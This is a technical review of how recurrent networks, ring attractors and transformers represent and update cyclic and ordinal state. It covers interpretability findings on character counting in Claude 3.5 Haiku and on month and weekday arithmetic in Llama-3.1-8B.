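The spread is the average distance between a state and the centre of all the states that represent the same value. The separation is the smallest distance between two such centres. Both are measured in the network's output scores. When q is below 0.5, a state at the average distance from its own centre is closer to that centre than to any other.

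In the tanh and State-gated networks, q stayed below 0.5 throughout runs of 1,500 steps. In Mamba and Mamba-3, q was too high from the start. In Negative Mamba and the Token-gated RNN, q started low and rose. Most of the spread in these last two networks was at first outside the directions that separate the symbolic states, but it shifted into those directions as the networks approached failure.

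Across 107 training runs on S₃, the step at which q passed 0.5 predicted how long the network would last, with a correlation of 0.87 between their logarithms. The networks usually failed somewhat later, when q was close to 1. This supports the account of accumulating error only indirectly, because the theorem concerns exact affine updates and Chung and colleagues could not extract the predicted rate of drift from a trained network to check it.

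Earlier work found that networks can learn to round their states. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020), noise during training pushed the neurons towards their extreme values, and the states gathered into separate clusters. The networks recovered from small disturbances and handled sequences several orders of magnitude longer than those in training. *State-Denoised Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) instead added a separate attractor network to remove noise from the state.

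### How a ring attractor compares

An exact affine counter keeps errors in both the angle and the distance from the centre. A ring attractor keeps only errors in the angle, and seven discrete attractors keep neither kind.

A ring attractor can correct the distance from the centre because it is not affine. Its neurons cannot fire at negative rates, so the strength of the feedback depends on the state. This correction matters over long periods because small errors compound. If an affine counter multiplied its state by 0.99 instead of 1 at each step, the state would shrink to 0.004% of its original size after 1,000 steps, and any noise would swamp it.

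The ring attractor, though, corrects errors in the angle no better than the affine counter does. Khona and Fiete point out that in a network of N neurons, only about 1/N of a random disturbance acts along a one-dimensional attractor such as the ring. But that part accumulates in both systems, so a reliable count needs a mechanism that also corrects the angle.

*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2026) compares the two designs in simulation. A weak, uneven input to a ring of neurons gave the bump p evenly spaced resting places, or wells, and a pulse of input moved the bump on by a whole number of wells. With the wells, the bump made no wrong moves in 32,000 steps, even at the strongest noise tested. Without them, it slipped in 12% of steps at that noise level.

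Several such rings together can count much further than one. Rings with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 wells have 28 wells in total, but if they advance together, they take 2,310 steps to all return to their starting positions at once. He and Wu used sets of rings as counters that a trained network could move but not read. The network could only look up what it had stored when a counter was last at the same position. After the network had trained on strings of at most five symbols, He and Wu added larger counters, and it reversed a string of a million symbols without error. That test used exact counters, but trained networks also gave the same answers on simulated neurons in all 1,920 noise-free test cases.

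### Learning to take the next step

He and Wu designed the pulse that moves the bump in their rings. Brownell (2026) asked in *Learning Discrete Successor Transitions in Continuous Attractor Networks* whether an attractor network can learn such steps without a signal that specifies how far to move. The network first learned to hold each of the digits 0 to 9 as a stable bump. It then learned to move from each digit to the next, with 0 following 9, and stay there.

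Brownell compared two layouts. In one, the neurons formed a ring, so 9 was next to 0. In the other, they formed a line folded back and forth, with 0 and 9 at opposite ends. In trials of 40 time steps, accuracy was 100% on the ring and 94.5% to 100% on the line, but many of these successes were brief pulses at the right digit that soon faded.

Brownell then extended the trials to 120 steps and scored only the late part, after the external input had faded. The ring was still 100% accurate. The line was 88% accurate if the network had first practised counting, and 84% if it had not. Its errors clustered at breaks in the layout, especially the step from 9 to 0. A network that missed only that step, every time, would score 90%. The learned connections could slide the bump to a neighbouring position but could not reliably move it from one end of the line to the other.

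Giving the network extra time to settle before each step did not help. The line still reached at most 88%, and without the counting practice the ring fell to 36.5%.

Even the ring failed when it had to learn steps in both directions. After training on both +1 and −1, some bumps did not move, others stopped one digit off, and getting one direction to work often made the other worse. These were small networks with two hand-designed layouts and a local learning rule, so other networks may do better. The trained compass network of Cueva, Wang and colleagues learned to move its bump both ways, but it received the turning speed as an input.

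## How transformers track a changing state

A ring attractor has to store its current angle because it can't revisit the turns that produced it. A transformer can instead attend to every earlier token and recompute the answer whenever it is needed. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with recurrent networks, which must fit everything they will need later into their current state. The two methods can give the same answers, but they respond differently to a disturbance.

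### Three ways to add up turns

Suppose a prompt starts with Monday and then moves forward 2, 3 and 4 days. The moves add up to 9 days, which leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 7, so the answer is Wednesday.

A transformer could update the day one step at a time, from Monday to Wednesday, then to Saturday, then to Wednesday. Each update needs the result of the one before, and a layer can use only what lower layers have produced. This method therefore needs one layer per turn, so three layers for these three turns and 100 layers for 100 turns.

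A transformer could also add up all the turns at once. An attention layer that weights the turns +2, +3 and +4 equally returns their average, 3. Multiplying by the number of turns gives 9, and an MLP can reduce that modulo 7 to 2. One block is enough for any number of turns, but longer sequences need more precision. With 100 turns, changing one by a day moves the average by only 0.01. The turns also have to be represented as ordinary numbers. If they were points on the weekday circle, their average would point towards +3 rather than towards their sum.

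Or the model could combine neighbours in pairs. In the first layer, the token "+2" combines its turn with Monday to get Wednesday, while the token "+4" combines its turn with the +3 before it to get +7, which leaves the day unchanged. In the second layer, the last token combines these two results to get Wednesday. Each layer doubles the stretch of history that a token covers.

| Number of turns | Layers, step by step | Layers, one sum | Layers, in pairs |
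|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 10 |

If an experimenter changes the state at the token "+3" from Saturday to Sunday, a model that updates the day step by step will change its final answer from Wednesday to Thursday. A model that adds up the whole history or combines steps in pairs will still answer Wednesday, because its last token never reads the changed state. Researchers could therefore find the correct running day at every token even if the model never passes the day from one token to the next.

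### What models learn from rearrangements

Moves around the week give the same total in any order. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models on a task in which order matters, tracking three or five objects through a series of rearrangements, or permutations. Swapping the first two letters of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, but making the same swaps in the opposite order gives CAB. The researchers generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements, and the models had to give the objects' order after each rearrangement. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model with 12 layers.

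Li and colleagues tested which method a model used by comparing pairs of sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement and so ended in different orders. While the model processed one sequence, they replaced its activations for the first t tokens at a chosen layer with those from the other sequence, a technique called activation patching. If this switches the answer, those t tokens still held information about the first rearrangement that the model later used. In a model that updates step by step, this information moves along by one token per layer, whereas in a model that works in pairs, the distance roughly doubles with each layer.

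They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the current order from the activations. In a model that works in pairs, a probe should succeed at about 8 of the 100 positions after three layers and 64 after six. In a model that updates step by step, it should succeed at only 3 positions after three layers and 6 after six.

The trained models fell into two groups. In one group, the results of both tests matched the method of combining pairs. Models in the other group first computed whether the total number of swaps was even or odd (its parity), then found the rest of the answer by combining pairs. Some of their early attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, attended mainly to the rearrangements that consist of an odd number of swaps, and counting those is enough to get the parity. These models therefore seem to have computed a cyclic value from the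 whole history rather than by flipping a stored state.

No model showed the pattern expected from updating the state one step at a time, a method that would let a 12-layer network track only about a dozen rearrangements. No model solved the whole task in a fixed number of layers either, although this is possible for three objects. Li and colleagues caution that their tests can rule out a method but cannot prove that a model uses exactly the method it matches.

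Chance played a large part in which method a model learned, and changing only the order of the training examples could change the outcome. Pretrained Pythia models usually combined pairs without the parity step, whereas those trained from scratch usually learned parity first. Models using either method were almost perfect up to about the training length and then failed abruptly, although those without the parity step tended to stay accurate on longer sequences.

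This abrupt failure suggests that the models had not learned one update that they could repeat any number of times. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested that idea with sums modulo m, using more than 200,000 training runs. For each task they searched for the smallest training set that was enough, then calculated a sharing factor:

κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint.

Here Nₙ is the number of examples a network needs to learn sequences of length n alone, and N_joint is the number it needs to learn all lengths up to L together. If a network uses the same update at every length, examples of one length help it learn the others, and κ is well above 1.

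For sums modulo 5 and lengths up to 10, the transformer's κ was about 1 or lower in every format. When the transformer wrote out the running sums, κ was 0.28, which means it needed 3.6 times as many examples to learn all the lengths together as to learn each one separately. Recurrent networks had a κ well above 1, except when they had to read the whole sequence before writing out its running sums.

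### Why depth can run out

Mozer and colleagues argue that the transformer's design is at odds with tracking a state. In general, a new state depends on the old state and the latest input:

s(t) = f(s(t−1), x(t)).

If a model computes the state s(t−1) at layer 6, it can compute s(t) at layer 7 at the earliest. Each update moves the state at least one layer deeper, so the number of layers limits how many updates the model can make this way.

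The lower layers at later tokens cannot read a state computed in a higher layer, so errors can occur long before the state reaches the top layer. Mozer and colleagues give the example of a man who takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. A model may identify this as a river bank only in its deeper layers. If the next question is whether he will find a cash machine there, the lower layers process the question without that result, and the model may answer as if he had gone to a financial bank. Earlier experiments on Gemma 2 9B, a model with public weights, linked errors to this kind of delay.

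The argument applies fully only when the updates must happen one after another. Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that a model can often combine many updates into one, as in the method of pairs. They cite a proof that about log n layers are necessary and sufficient to recognize strings of length n in regular languages, a class of problems that includes counting modulo k. If each added layer doubled the number of updates a model could handle, 30 layers would cover a billion. But the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

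A transformer can also look up what it needs instead of tracking a state. If a fact appears early in the text and matters only much later, a recurrent network has to keep it in its hidden state until then, whereas a transformer can retrieve it from the context. A transformer can track two people's locations separately, so an update to one doesn't push the computation of the other into later layers.

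### Writing the state down

Chain-of-thought reasoning also gets around the depth limit, because the model writes out intermediate results before its answer. If it writes "Wednesday", that word enters at the bottom layer, so the model can use all of its layers to compute the next update.

Ebrahimi and colleagues found that transformers learn to track a state much more easily when they can see their earlier results. For sums modulo 5 over sequences of up to 20 numbers, a transformer needed about 1,700 training examples if it read the whole sequence and then wrote out the running sums, with each sum available for the next step. It needed two million if it had to give each running sum as it read the corresponding number, without seeing its earlier sums. An LSTM, which carries its state forward from step to step, needed 80 examples for this second task.

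*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens inside a transformer as it writes. A model similar to GPT-2 learned three tasks, each with 60 possible states. One was addition modulo 60. In the other two, A₄ × ℤ₅ and A₅, the order of the inputs matters, and A₅ is the hardest of the three in theory. The prompt listed all the inputs, and the model then wrote the state reached after each one. It was almost perfectly accurate on all three tasks, even on long sequences where a transformer without written steps failed.

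The researchers also checked whether the model was relying only on the inputs instead of the states it had written. They divided the possible inputs into subsets, trained the model on sequences that each used a single subset, and tested it on sequences that mixed them. A shortcut based on the inputs alone should have failed on the mixtures. The transformer still answered correctly, which suggests that it used its written states. An LSTM did not generalize in this way.

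A finite state automaton is a system with a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input. With 60 states and 60 inputs there are 3,600 combinations, 60 of which lead to any given state. Zhang and colleagues found neurons in the late MLP layers that were each active mainly for the combinations leading to one state. They could match 90% of the neurons in the most important layer to a state, and that layer supplied 72% of the increase in the correct state's score.

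They traced this circuit on A₅, whose 60 states do not form a single cycle, so the model could update its state with something like a lookup table instead of an angle. A model could do the same for weekdays with a table of only 49 entries, seven leading to each day. Good performance on a cyclic task is therefore not evidence that a model rotates a value around a circle.

Writing the state out also rounds it, as in the rounded weekday counter of the previous section. Even if the activations are slightly wrong, the model has to write one of 60 symbols, and the next step starts from that symbol.

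### Sequences longer than those in training

In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to track five coloured balls through 2 to 10 swaps and tested them on up to 80. Some models had a separate set of weights for every layer. Others applied the same layer, or the same four layers, once for each swap. The table shows how often each model got the final positions of all five balls right.

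| Model | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 7 separate layers | 28.1% | 0% |
| 12 separate layers, wider | 38.1% | 0% |
| 1 repeated layer | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| 4 repeated layers, wider | 99.4% | 35.1% |

The two smaller models both scored perfectly within the training range, so their training scores did not show the difference. Repeating layers helped a great deal just beyond that range, but even the best repeated models were close to guessing at 40 to 80 swaps. The computation was apparently not accurate enough to repeat indefinitely.

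The advantage also depended on the model's input. When Jung and colleagues added the usual signals for each token's absolute position, the single repeated layer's accuracy on 11 to 19 swaps fell from 90.6% to 18.0%. They suggest that these signals tie the computation to positions the model saw in training.

A more direct remedy is to pass the state from one token to the next. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) divided a transformer's layers into two parts. The lower part processes the tokens in parallel. The upper part processes them in order and receives its final output from the previous token, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the sequence. After training on at most 40 bits, two versions of this model always gave the correct parity for 256 bits, while an ordinary transformer was right half the time, no better than guessing. On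 sequences of swaps eight times as long as those in training, one version got the final order right 97% of the time, compared with under 1% for the ordinary transformer.

Without the feedback, the model performed at chance on both tasks. When the model updated the feedback only once every four tokens, it still got the parity of 64 bits right 99% of the time, but its accuracy after 64 swaps fell from 100% to 20%. This may be because a few layers can easily add up four bits at once but have more trouble combining four swaps.

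### How a language model counts characters

Line breaking is an ordinal example in a large language model that had no special training for the task. Many texts have lines of limited width, and predicting where a line will end requires a running count of its characters, but the model receives only tokens of varying length. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) explains how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this task.

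In one prompt, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has reached 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop. Only eight are left, so the model predicts a line break. In a matching prompt where the next word is "tin", the word fits, so the model writes it.

Averaging the residual stream after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150 gives 150 points along a winding curve. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation between these points, and in the three that capture the most, the curve looks like a helix. It bends back towards itself but never closes, since a count of 150 is not next to a count of 1, so the representation is curved but not cyclic.

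The curve is a compromise between putting the counts on a straight line and giving each count its own direction. On a straight line from zero, either neighbouring counts would be too close together to distinguish or the highest counts would need very long vectors. Separate directions would take 150 dimensions. Winding the line through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart and the vectors about the same length. As a side effect, the similarity between two counts drops below zero as the distance between them grows, then rises again at still greater distances.

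Gurnee and colleagues also broke the activations down into features, directions that each respond to a particular property of the text. Ten features cover the character counts. Each responds to a limited range of counts, and the ranges widen as the count rises. The researchers compare the features to place cells. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found similar hill-shaped responses to position in models with public weights.

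**Building the count.** The model gets the count by adding up token lengths, mostly in its attention heads. Five heads in the first layer each write a vector that moves along an almost straight line as the count rises. Different heads cover different parts of the range, so their sum traces a curve. This sum accounts for 93% of the variation in the true count. Heads in the second layer use these curved inputs to refine the estimate, and 11 heads across the two layers together account for 97%. A single head could not produce the curve, because it only averages its inputs and applies a fixed linear map, so it cannot add much curvature.

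The first attention layer cannot read a running count from the previous token, because no lower layer has computed one. It has to work out the count from the tokens themselves. The second layer could read earlier counts, but most of the estimate is already there before it acts. The model therefore recomputes most of the count at every position instead of adding each new token's length to a stored total.

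**Comparing the count with the line width.** The model also represents the width of earlier lines, on a separate curve, at the newline tokens that end them. In the residual stream, the directions for a count and an equal width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, where 1 would mean that they point the same way. In some attention heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, the query and key weights rotate the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, with a similarity close to 1. These heads then attend strongly to the newline when the count is just below the width, meaning the line is nearly full.

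The same rotation works for every line width. Multiplying the count and width as plain numbers would not work as a comparison, because the product keeps growing as the line fills up and has no peak near the end. A single boundary head leaves some distances ambiguous. For example, one head gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. The model sums the outputs of several heads with different offsets, which distinguishes all the distances that matter.

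The network's late layers represent the space left and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate cases where the word fits from cases where it does not.

The head applies this fixed rotation to compare two values. Velocity integration, which may look similar because it turns a bump, updates a stored value by rotating it a different amount for each movement.

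To test whether the model uses this count, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line. They made the change in three neighbouring layers and at the last two tokens, so that the two counts would agree. The result shows that later layers use the count, but not how long a single change in one layer would last.

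### Looped transformers

A looped transformer sends its activations through the same block of layers several times before it produces an output. Because it applies the same function repeatedly, it can have true attractors, unlike an ordinary transformer. Looping alone does not solve the depth problem. Mozer and colleagues point out that if all tokens go through the loop in parallel, each new state must still appear later in the computation than the old one, so the number of passes limits the number of state updates.

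In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped language models for 128 passes each and measured how quickly the activations approached their final values. Three settled within a few passes, but the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting.

In the models that settled, the state kept moving within each pass. Suppose the block has four layers, and the states after them are P₁, P₂, P₃ and P₄. Once the model has settled, every pass takes the state through the same four points, so its trajectory is a closed loop. Each layer has its own fixed point, and every pass ends at P₄.

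The position on such a looping trajectory depends only on which layer has just run. It would go through the same sequence whether the prompt was about Friday or Saturday, so it does not store a cyclic value such as the weekday. To do so, the model would need a different loop for each of the seven days. In a ring attractor, by contrast, the position on the ring is the stored value.

The settled states of these models also depend on the input. All three models that settled add the original input again at every pass. A one-number version shows the effect:

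x → 0.5x + e,

where e is the input. With e = 3, x approaches 6 from any starting value, and after a push to 7 the error is down to 0.03 within five passes. With e = 4, x approaches 8 instead. The push disappears because the input keeps specifying the answer, just as a visible landmark pulls the bump back to its bearing.

In trained models, a matrix replaces the factor 0.5, alongside a nonlinear part. Blayney and colleagues report that the matrix's largest eigenvalue has an absolute value between 0.45 and 0.52 in three ordinary language models that other researchers had converted to loops. They also trained small models with this factor fixed in advance, using at most 16 passes. With a factor of 0.25, predictions stayed stable well beyond 16 passes. With a factor of 1, the activations kept growing and the predictions got worse.

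Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, build the attractor into the design. In their Attractor Models, an ordinary transformer proposes an output y₀, and a smaller module refines it:

y(t+1) = T(y(t), y₀).

The model stops refining y when y has almost stopped changing. Every step uses y₀, so the refinement can undo a change to y, but a change to y₀ moves the fixed point. Training also brought the proposals so close to their fixed points, which act as attractors, that the researchers could remove the refinement afterwards with little loss.

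Some looped models oscillate from one pass to the next as they settle. In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) asked whether this motion does anything in two small models, FPRM and HRM, that solve puzzles such as Sudoku. Near a solution, FPRM's state jumps back and forth across it, while HRM's state spirals in.

A slow oscillation can hold up everything connected to it. For example, let u be an oscillating part of the error and v the rest:

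u(t+1) = −0.9 u(t)

v(t+1) = 0.5 v(t) + 0.1 u(t).

Without u, the error v would shrink to 1% of its size in seven steps. But u takes 44 steps to shrink that far and keeps feeding into v, so v eventually shrinks by only 10% per step as well.

To test this in the trained models, Park and Rusch removed the oscillating part once, when the state was already near a solution, and then let the model continue. FPRM settled sooner and gave the same answer, and the effect on its settling time closely matched the prediction. But when they began suppressing the oscillation before the answer had stabilized, and kept suppressing it, FPRM performed worse. The oscillation therefore seems to support the computation early on and only delay it near the end.

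They then designed a model called QRR, whose state can rotate without affecting its answer. The state at each token is a list of complex numbers. Multiplying the whole list and the model's record of its recent motion by e^(iφ) rotates all later states by φ and leaves the output unchanged. The angle is therefore neutral, like the angle of a ring attractor, but it could not serve as a memory of the weekday because no output depends on it. The state can keep rotating after the answer has settled, so QRR stops once rotation is the only change left. On a set of hard Sudoku puzzles, it stopped after a median of 27 steps, compared with 122 for FPRM.

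## Circles in language models and whether the models compute with them

Small transformers trained only on modular addition place numbers on circles and add them by adding angles. Language models also arrange weekdays and months in circles. One of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then converting the result to a month. Because of the circular arrangement, researchers had expected language models to add angles here too, turning halfway round the year.

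### Addition on circles in a small transformer

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, then worked out its method from the weights. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. For thousands of passes through the training pairs, the network did well only on those pairs. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

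The trained network gives each number a an angle of 2πka/113 and represents it by the cosine and sine of that angle. The whole number k determines how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle. To add two angles α and β, the network uses the identities

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

The attention and MLP layers compute the products. For each possible answer c, the final step computes the cosine of the angle for a + b − c, which is 1 when c is correct.

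With only one circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. If k = 1, for example, the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up their scores. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

To test whether the network uses these circles, Nanda and colleagues removed individual frequencies from its output scores. Removing any of the five made its predictions much worse, so the network depends on them. Removing everything except the five cut the prediction error by 70%, so the rest did not help.

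Even this task has solutions other than circles of this kind. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes follow-up work in which networks trained with different settings learned different mechanisms for the same sums.

### Weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues looked for circles in language models trained on ordinary text. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Similar directions may belong to one feature with several dimensions, so they grouped these and searched for groups that they could not split into simpler parts. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on this test. All three formed circles, and Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months.

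Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles by changing them. They located the circle's plane in the activation at the word for the day, moved the state to another day's point, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

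The circle therefore carries enough information for later layers to identify the starting day. But a model that read "Friday" from the circle and then looked up the answer in a table would pass the same test. GPT-2 also has the circles, although it does barely better than chance on the weekday questions. Researchers disagree about whether points between two days mean anything. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines this question using sentences that leave it unclear which of two weekdays is meant.

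### Where the circles come from

Circles can arise from word counts alone, as Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show. They start with word embeddings, an older and simpler technique that gives each word a single fixed vector based on the words that appear near it. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j appear close together. The embeddings depend on a table with entries

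Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

An entry is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and about 0.67 if they appear together twice as often as chance predicts. The coordinates of the word vectors are approximately the leading eigenvectors of this table, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

In the month table for English Wikipedia, the entry for two months depends mainly on the time between them. For example, January and February have about the same entry as November and December. Each row is then the previous row shifted by one place, with the last entry moved to the front. Mathematicians call such a table circulant.

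The four seasons make a small example, with invented numbers:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Summer | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Winter | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

The cosines of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° are (1, 0, −1, 0). Multiplying the table by this list gives 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 1 for the spring row, 0.4 + 0 − 0.4 + 0 = 0 for the summer row, and −1 and 0 for the other two. The result equals the original list, so the list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. The corresponding sines, (0, 1, 0, −1), also form an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.

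Of the other two eigenvectors, the alternating list (1, −1, 1, −1) has an eigenvalue of only 0.2 because neighbouring seasons partly cancel. The constant list (1, 1, 1, 1) has an eigenvalue of 1.8, but it gives every season the same coordinate, so it disappears when we subtract the average. The cosine and sine are therefore the two leading coordinates, and they put spring at (0.71, 0), summer at (0, 0.71), autumn at (−0.71, 0) and winter at (0, −0.71), in order around a circle.

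The same happens with any number of evenly spaced items. Two items at an equal distance on either side of a given item have the same entry in its row, and their cosines add up to

cos(θ + φ) + cos(θ − φ) = 2 cos φ cos θ.

Every such pair gives a multiple of cos θ, so the whole row does too. If words appear together less often the further apart they are in the cycle, the slowest wave usually has the largest eigenvalue. For months, this wave completes one cycle a year. The waves in the next pair each complete two cycles a year, and this pair bends the circle into a saddle shape.

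Ordinal values follow a similar rule, except that their table doesn't wrap around. Karkada and colleagues predicted an open, rippled curve for the years 1700 to 2020, and found one in both word embeddings and Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. The character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku also lie on an open, rippled curve.

Karkada and colleagues then tested what would happen if no sentence linked two months. They did not delete sentences and train again. Instead, they set every entry for a pair of months to 0, as if months appeared together only by chance, and recalculated the embeddings. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left May out when choosing the axes, because "may" is also a verb.)

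The circle remained because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" appears more often near "August". The month pairs make up only 144 of the table's 625 million entries, and the rest still contain information about the time of year. A table of the twelve months and ten seasonal words was enough to restore the months' order, but one with the number words "one" to "seventeen" was not.

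*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extended the theory to other kinds of symmetry. In 371 chorales by Bach, how often two chords appear together stays about the same if both move up by the same interval or both are turned upside down. The theory then predicts two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor chords, in the order musicians call the circle of fifths. The predicted positions matched the calculated embeddings with an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

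For stars and constellations, the theory uses the angle between them in the sky and predicts a sphere with finer patterns added to it. Storan and colleagues found this structure in the activations of the language model Mistral Large 2, with a similarity of 0.92 to the true positions on the sphere. Embeddings from four stargazing guides reached 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled names. The proofs apply only to word embeddings, so the match with language models is an empirical finding. Many groups of words lack this symmetry.

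None of this involves dynamics. The algebra resembles that of the ring equation, but the word table is a set of counts without feedback, and the calculation extracts its eigenvectors once. The resulting embeddings form the same circle but have no activity that could drift or return after a push.

### How Llama finds the month six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild*, by Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, examines how Llama-3.1-8B uses its circles. The researchers asked the model which month, weekday or hour comes a given distance after a starting point. For distances of up to one full cycle, it answered correctly 82% of the time for months, 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours. They also tested distances of up to two cycles. The table groups all these questions by the sum of the starting point and the distance, counting January and Monday as 1.

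| Task | All questions | Sum within one cycle | Between one and two cycles | Between two and three cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 65% | 100% | 68% | 31% |
| Weekdays | 71% | 95% | 88% | 25% |
| Hours | 71% | 100% | 81% | 18% |

If the model added months by rotating a point around a circle, finding the month four months after November should be no harder than finding the month four months after January. The drop in accuracy suggests that the model treats the cycle as having a start and an end. The drop could also have other causes, such as fewer examples of long distances in the training text, so the researchers examined the model's internals.

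The researchers searched for small parts of the residual stream that each hold one piece of the problem, such as the starting month. For instance, they copied the candidate part for the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April". If that part does hold the starting month, the model should answer December, two months after October.

These tests trace the calculation at the last token of the prompt. The distance arrives there at layer 15 of 32, followed by the starting month, day or hour, and the MLP in layer 18 combines the two. For weekdays, replacing either the day or the distance just before this MLP gave the expected answer more than 98% of the time. Just after the MLP, the researchers could no longer change the inputs cleanly, but they could change the answer 98% of the time.

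#### Moving sums between tasks

If the MLP computes an ordinary sum, that sum should work in other tasks. Feucht and colleagues took the state at layer 18 from the prompt "6+8=" and put the relevant part into questions about months. The model tended to answer "February", the month that corresponds to 14. Such transfers gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three tasks, and for months they did about as well as the unmodified model.

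They also tried the reverse, moving the state from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, and the model tended to answer 14. Across the month questions, it never answered with a month, and it gave the expected sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high.

The reverse transfer also kept 3 and 15 apart, although both stand for March. A position on a twelve-month circle could not do this, because it does not record completed turns. The state at layer 18 is therefore an ordinal number, not yet cyclic. Even for month questions the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the transfer revealed the correct sum 63% of the time. Many of the errors in the table therefore come from converting the sum into a month.

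#### Circles of ten instead of twelve

The sum itself does lie on circles, but their periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers. The next table shows the ideal angles on four of these circles for the problem "six months after August".

| Period | August (8) | Six | Their sum | Numbers with this angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 2, 4, 6, 8, … |
| 5 | 216° | 72° | 288° | 4, 9, 14, 19, … |
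| 10 | 288° | 216° | 144° | 4, 14, 24, 34, … |
| 20 | 144° | 108° | 252° | 14, 34, 54, 74, … |

The larger periods separate numbers that have the same position on the circles with smaller periods, such as 4 and 14. The smaller periods help to separate neighbours, since 13 and 14 are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2 but only 18° apart on the circle with period 20.

Feucht and colleagues located these circles using addition problems alone, then used them to steer the answers to the other tasks. For "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should turn July into June. On average, steering moved the answer to the intended month, weekday or hour, but they had to make the new signal ten times as strong as the original. Steering also mostly failed for some questions, such as "three months after January", while working well for others, such as "seven months after January".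 The circles influence the answer, but at normal strength they may be too weak to override the rest of the computation.

#### The 28 neurons

Most of the work in this MLP depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total. Feucht and colleagues picked them out because their output goes largely into the part of the residual stream that holds the sum. Silencing them reduced accuracy from 95% to 24% on addition, from 81% to 37% on months, from 92% to 41% on weekdays and from 93% to 51% on hours. When the researchers silenced all the other neurons in the MLP instead, accuracy stayed between 78% and 90% on the four tasks. (The month and hour scores of the intact model were slightly lower in this experiment than in the first.)

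The neurons fall into groups, one for each period. Within a group, each neuron pushes the state in its own direction on the circle, and the combined push points to the sum. The group for period 2 has only two neurons. Without them, the model gave more weight to the months on either side of the correct one.

Each neuron computes two values from its input and multiplies them. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one value depends mainly on the starting point and the other mainly on the distance. In one neuron with period 5, for example, the first value responds to hours divisible by five, such as 15:00, and the second to distances such as six or eleven hours. The small network studied by Nanda and colleagues also needed products like these to add angles.

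#### When the month circle returns

The circle of starting months is present at the word for the month across successive layers. At the last token, the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer was already recoverable at layer 18. The model therefore seems to add first and only later represent the result as a month. How it converts a sum of 14 into February is still unknown.

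This account is compatible with the experiment by Engels and colleagues. If later layers use the circle at the word "August" to identify the month, moving the state to September's point should change the 8 to a 9 and the answer to March.

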